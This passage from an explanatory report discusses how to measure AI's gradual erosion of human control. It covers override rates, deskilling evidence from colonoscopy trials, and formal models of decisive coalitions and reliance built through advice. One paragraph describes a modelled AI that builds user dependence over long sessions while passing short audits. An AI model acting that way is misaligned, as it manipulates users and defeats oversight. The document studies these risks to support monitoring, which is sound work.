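A company with many branches could avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which branches get the software first. The branches that get it early and those that get it late would then differ at the start only by chance. The Los Angeles policing trial randomized days instead of places, so no division went without the software for the whole trial. Randomizing branches would require keeping some waiting for years, and managers who believe in the software may not agree to that.

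Entrenchment can also mean that a practice becomes harder to change or spreads more widely, and each of these needs its own measurement. If a court ordered every lender to stop using postcodes, researchers could count how many months each took to comply. To study spread, they could check whether a lender that bought a supplier's software then made decisions more like those of the supplier's other customers.

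### Overrides, time and authority

Comparisons on this scale take years, so institutions may want earlier warning signs. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation, suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He is mainly interested in trends, because each decision to delegate may make sense by itself even when thousands of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

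A low override rate may just mean the advice is good. Imagine two benefits offices that each handle 1,000 cases a month and override the software in 20 of them. In one office, the software made 20 mistakes and the staff caught them all. In the other, it made 100 and the staff missed 80. Each office can find out which situation it is in by mixing in test cases with deliberately wrong advice and counting how many the staff catch.

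The same test can detect fading attention. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions. If staff caught 80% of the planted mistakes in January and 50% in December, something would be wrong even if the override rate had barely changed. Officials can also override good advice out of prejudice, so a high override rate isn't necessarily healthy.

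The average time officials spend on a decision can rise even when they spend less time on comparable cases. Suppose an office has 90 easy cases that take 2 minutes each and 10 hard ones that take 30, for an average of 4.8 minutes. It then hands the easy cases to software and cuts the time for hard ones to 20 minutes. The average for cases decided by a person has more than quadrupled, but each of those cases gets a third less time than before. Comparing similar cases before and after would reveal the cut. It would not show how much thought each case received, since an official may spend all 20 minutes filling in forms.

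The number of tasks an AI handles is a poor measure of its authority, because tasks differ so much in importance. Software that books rooms, sends reminders and files letters has less power over applicants than software that only chooses which 20 of 500 a manager sees. Boudreaux calls this second kind of power *agenda control*. The manager makes every final choice and may never override anything, but can't choose someone who isn't on the list. An employer could measure the effect by asking managers to assess a random sample of the applicants the software left out.

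Kulveit and colleagues have suggested indicators for whole societies, such as AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions. According to EconoTimes, they don't specify what level should prompt action. AI's share of output could rise greatly while people kept control of it, so these figures would be more informative alongside evidence about who can still change what an institution does.

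### Whether people could take the work back

An institution can abandon a system only if somebody can do the work without it. Boudreaux gives loss of skill and the cost of removing AI from many processes at once as reasons why people might be unable to recover control. Studies of skill therefore provide evidence about how reversible a change is, even when the system does nothing harmful.

The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced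 with those done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

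The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and a lot else changed that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the extra workload could itself have made doctors miss more.

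The later patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

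The examinations that used AI give some support to these other explanations. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than without AI in the same months but less than before they started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the unassisted doctors in them had become worse. Alternatively, the workload or the waiting-list patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

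Comparison centres would have helped settle this, because the screening programme stopped nationwide. If detection at similar centres without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% that winter, the estimated effect of AI would have been a drop of about 2 points instead of 6.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 mm or larger.

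| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors found more while they used AI, but the researchers could not show that the doctors had learned anything lasting.

When the researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, a hospital that stopped using the AI could expect its doctors to recover their skills.

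The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a smaller lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, with 95% confidence. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. The less experienced group also reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. The trial also had no doctors who worked without AI throughout.

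Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after hospitals introduced AI. This study has a similar problem, because doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time.

In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a decline in one skill need not be harmful if doctors give more attention to something else, such as inspecting the hidden parts of the bowel. They want hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI off and to track performance with and without it separately. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for well-designed trials.

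Colonoscopy may also be an easy skill to recover, because these doctors kept doing the whole procedure themselves, unlike caseworkers who have lost their jobs. Evidence from other workplaces is mixed so far. EconoTimes reports that an April 2026 study of more than 20 companies by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that workers were supervising automated systems more and operating processes by hand less, but that the skills they needed had not changed consistently.

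### Formal measures of disempowerment

Several researchers have tried to define loss of influence mathematically. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, the RAND report behind the interview, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use different measures from the three indicators above. They count *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would take away this power. They propose tracking how such coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

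Suppose a five-member lending committee decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

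In the last row, the AI systems can decide without the people, who can no longer decide anything without an AI's vote. The size of a minimal coalition is three in every row, so tracking it would not reveal this change. If the lender instead removed two of the five people and left their seats empty, the size would fall from three to two.

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions and regular checks on whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. Institutions can use their model to count decisive coalitions, but a list of voters can miss informal influence. If a committee of five people deciding by majority followed a model's advice 90% of the time, the count would still show ten human coalitions.

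That kind of influence is the subject of Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. The paper models one person and an AI that can only give advice, and tracks how much of the person's behaviour follows it:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

- **εₜ** is the share of behaviour that follows the advice in round t.
- **η** is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance.
- **δ** is how quickly reliance fades.

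Suppose a driver never follows an app's directions at first, with η at 0.10 and δ at 0.05. After ten journeys she follows the app 54% of the time, and her reliance approaches 67%. Flattering or engaging messages would raise η and make her rely on it more.

Oberman then defines a *disempowerment index*. It starts with how well the person could have done alone at the outset, judged by the goals she had then, and subtracts how well she can now expect to do. Suppose the driver could originally have achieved 80 points on her own scale and can now expect 72. Her index is 8, and it has three parts:

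- The advice has already led her into a situation where she could achieve only 75 points alone, which adds 5.
- She now relies on the app so much that she could guarantee herself only 60 points if its advice turned against her, which adds 15.
- The advice is in fact fairly good and lifts her from 60 points to 72, which subtracts 12.

If the advice improved until she could expect 80 points, the index would fall to zero, even though she could still guarantee herself only 60. Anyone using the index would need to report its parts separately, because good advice can hide a growing dependence on it.

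The model gives another reason to distrust one-off audits. In one worked example, an AI that seeks approval in every round has an incentive to build reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. An auditor who tested only short sessions could approve a system that would behave differently over a long relationship. Data on separate conversations, like those in the study of Claude users, cannot show how one person's reliance grows.

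Oberman acknowledges that the index compares people with a fixed baseline, although their unaided ability may decline with disuse. The index therefore leaves out the loss that the Polish researchers were looking for. The model also omits changes in what people want, and people who use advice to make a different plan of their own. Calculating the index for a real person would require estimating how she would have fared alone, which is the same difficulty that the comparison of lenders is meant to address.

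In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments that use AI able to match people at most intellectual work. These governments concentrate resources on visible crises, neglect slower problems and gradually lose the experts who could challenge the AI. In the paper's simulations, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt safeguards such as ways to contest decisions.

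Nobody can have measured those figures, because no government of this kind exists in which to observe how fast experts lose their skills. The paper cites older research on learning and organisations, including a 1989 psychology article about reaction-time tasks, but a rate of forgetting taken from that research might be badly wrong for a ministry that uses AI.

Small changes in that rate make a large difference. In a much simpler model, an agency can no longer recover once it has lost half its capacity. If it loses 4% of what remains each year, it reaches that point in 17 years. At 2.3% a year, it takes 30. If it loses 4% a year but training restores 5% of the missing capacity each year, it levels off at about 56% of its original capacity and never reaches that point. Repeated tests of unaided staff would show which of these paths a real agency was on.

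### What institutions would have to record

Most of the evidence for such studies has to come from the institutions themselves, and they would need to start collecting it before the software arrived. For the lender, useful records would include:

- several years of the officers' decisions, with the facts they had at the time and the results for each group
- the dates when the lender installed, updated or retrained the model, along with its cut-off scores and a working copy of each version
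- the model's advice in each case, what the officer would have decided before seeing it, the final decision and the reason for any override
- the options that the model removed before anyone saw them
- later outcomes, including those of a small random sample of applicants whom the lender approved regardless of the model's advice
- officers' results on regular days without the model, and on test cases with planted mistakes
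- complaints, and the time between the first warning about a problem and its correction

Researchers can run old versions of the model on new applications. If the 2024 version approves this year's southern applicants at the same rate as the 2026 version, a change in their approval rate since 2024 probably comes from the applicants or the loan officers. Approving some applicants at random would provide the repayment data that is missing for refused applicants, but some of those loans would go bad.

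One institution will often have too few records. Researchers need roughly 800 unassisted examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. A doctor who does 100 in each period can't tell a real decline from chance, so hospitals would have to pool their data and agree on what counts as an unassisted examination.

Pooling raises privacy problems because it may require sensitive details such as ethnicity or health. Institutions can sometimes run researchers' tests themselves and release only the totals, as Amsterdam did. This protects individuals, but outsiders must trust the institution to run the tests properly. Totals for very small groups can also still identify people.

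Lenders that don't use AI would also have to keep comparable records, but they have little reason to do so. A regulator could require the same basic figures from every lender.
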